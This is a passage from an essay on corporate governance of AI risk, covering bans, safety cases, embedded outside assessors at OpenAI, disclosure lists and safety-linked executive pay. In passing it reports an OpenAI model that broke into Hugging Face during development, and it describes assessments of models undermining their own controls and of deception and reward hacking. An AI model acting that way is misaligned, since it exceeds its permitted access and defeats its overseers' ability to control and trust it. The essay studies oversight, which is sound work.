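An outright ban avoids some of these calculations. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them unfairly because of the rating. A company can't defend a banned system by showing how much it earns. Lawmakers can use bans against diffuse and third-party harms that nobody has valued in money, but they have to name the practice in advance. Some bans still require an assessment of how serious the harm is. The Act's ban on manipulative AI, for example, applies only if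 the system causes or is likely to cause "significant harm".

A hard limit prevents the good that a forbidden product would have done. A rule against any fatal error would ban triage software that fatally misreads one patient in five million, even if the software also catches heart attacks that tired doctors miss. And a company can always relax a limit it set for itself.

### Arguing that a system is safe

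In a safety case, a company sets out a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. OpenAI has begun writing safety cases for its training runs.

The retailer might claim that its chatbot will not give a customer's address to anyone else. It could support this with three narrower claims: the chatbot can open only the logged-in customer's record, a filter blocks any address that gets through, and staff would shut the chatbot down within an hour of a leak. For the filter, it can cite the 3,000 planted addresses. For the access limits, it would describe how its engineers built the system, and for the shutdown it could report a practice drill. A critic can attack each claim separately, for example by asking whether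 the filter recognises an address spelled backwards.

A safety case mainly changes who has to produce evidence. In an ordinary budget meeting, the engineer who wants $15,000 for tests has to show that leaks are likely, which is nearly impossible after ten years without one. With a safety case, the manager who wants to launch the chatbot has to show that leaks are unlikely, and the ten-year record isn't enough to do that. This helps most with rare and catastrophic harms, but does little for harms outside the main claim. For example, a careful argument that a shopping assistant is secure against hackers could leave out the $2 a year that it costs each user.

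Safety cases take skilled staff a long time, and they can fail badly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that should have identified the danger. In a 2009 official review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the ministry's team accepted the work as finished.

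This is strong evidence for the objection to unscored risks, because people had written the hazards down and nobody acted on them. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, and anyone who checked could have seen how many hazards were still open. A rule against flying aircraft with an open hazard above a certain severity would have forced someone to check, though it might also have tempted staff to close hazards too quickly.

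### Assessors inside the company

A company that writes its own safety case also decides what counts as enough evidence. Outside assessors, who have no launch target to meet, can check the safety case. Until recently, they mostly tested finished AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also cannot show whether the developer's monitoring covers every copy of the model its staff use.

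In September 2026, after that break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The same month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended making such assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate concerns. OpenAI also published its own priorities and principles for assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

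On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI) gives the protocols. The terms differ by organisation. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).

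Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many records of past tests. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models that only OpenAI uses. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

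Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. This is a serious gap, because employees at BP's Texas City refinery knew about dangers that were not reflected in the injury rate. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

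Assessors are most useful for rare and catastrophic harms, because they can examine safeguards before anything goes wrong and can explain a concern in words. Transluce's work on manipulation might also uncover a slower harm. But the announced projects deal with alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they probably wouldn't cover losses to fraud victims or a gradual loss of skills. The developer has to provide staff time and computing power and accept some risk to its secrets. The assessors can embarrass the developer but cannot stop a release, and they depend on it for access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

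### A standard list of questions

Disclosure rules could reach the many companies that will never have assessors on site. Saeri and colleagues found that most large companies acknowledge no AI risks, and they propose that every company report on a standard list of risks. Companies would then answer further questions that depend on their sector and on whether they develop AI or only use it. If a hospital and a retailer used the same image-recognition model, the hospital would have to say whether the model misses more tumours on dark skin, and the retailer whether fraudsters can trick it into accepting fake returns. Each would also state what it does about the risk.

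On a standard list, silence becomes easier to notice. A developer can now leave misalignment out of its annual report without drawing attention, but it would have to leave a blank or write "not relevant" next to a direct question. The list could also include harms that never reach the company's accounts, including diffuse ones and the concentration of power. (Europe's double materiality rule has a similar aim for social and environmental harm in general.)

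Some evidence suggests that disclosure can change what companies do. After Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues that Saeri and colleagues cite. Emissions are a typical example of a diffuse harm to third parties, and the rule did not limit them or put a price on them.

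But emissions already had a unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide, so anyone can compare one company's emissions with another's or with last year's. A paragraph about overreliance on chatbots can't be compared that way, so the 8% is weak evidence of what a list of unmeasured AI risks would achieve. It may be better evidence for publishing a figure that already exists, such as the share of a platform's advertising revenue that comes from scams.

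A questionnaire for AI developers, which grew out of G7 talks, asks whether they use quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, but a company can answer with little detail. One developer's answer, in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, lists kinds of measure, such as how often outputs are flagged and expert judgement, and refers readers to the developer's other publications for some of the details. Saeri and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary and that nobody verifies the answers. A company's lawyers can complete such a form in a few days, without the company changing anything else. Compulsory audits would make empty answers riskier, but they would cost more and would need auditors who understand AI.

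### Paying executives for safety

Boards can also tie part of executives' pay to safety, so that managers no longer lose money by protecting other people. But choosing what to reward is difficult. At Texas City, BP included safety in its bonus formula but measured it by the injury rate. The drilling company Transocean repeated the mistake in 2010, when an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people. It told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its usual statistics, and awarded bonuses partly on that basis. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety portion of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

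A bonus for a low count of accidents rewards managers for reducing frequent harms, which most registers already record. For rare harms, a board can instead reward completed inspections or tests, or use its own judgement. In 2024, after foreign hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft announced that a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses would depend on the board's assessment of their cybersecurity work. Directors can make this assessment without a count of breaches. But Microsoft already had a business reason to care, because it loses customers when hackers get in. A board might be less strict about a harm that costs the company nothing.

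The company could also withhold the bonus until a rare harm has had time to appear. From 2015, British regulators required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years. Suppose the retailer withholds a $1 million bonus for ten years and cancels it if the chatbot leaks an address. With a 0.5% chance of a leak each year, the executive has a 4.9% chance of losing the money, so the expected loss is $49,000. Work that halves the risk is worth only about $24,000 to the executive over the decade, and an ordinary sales bonus could easily outweigh that. The threat of cancellation would not cover the $2 a year that each shopper loses, because no single event would trigger it.
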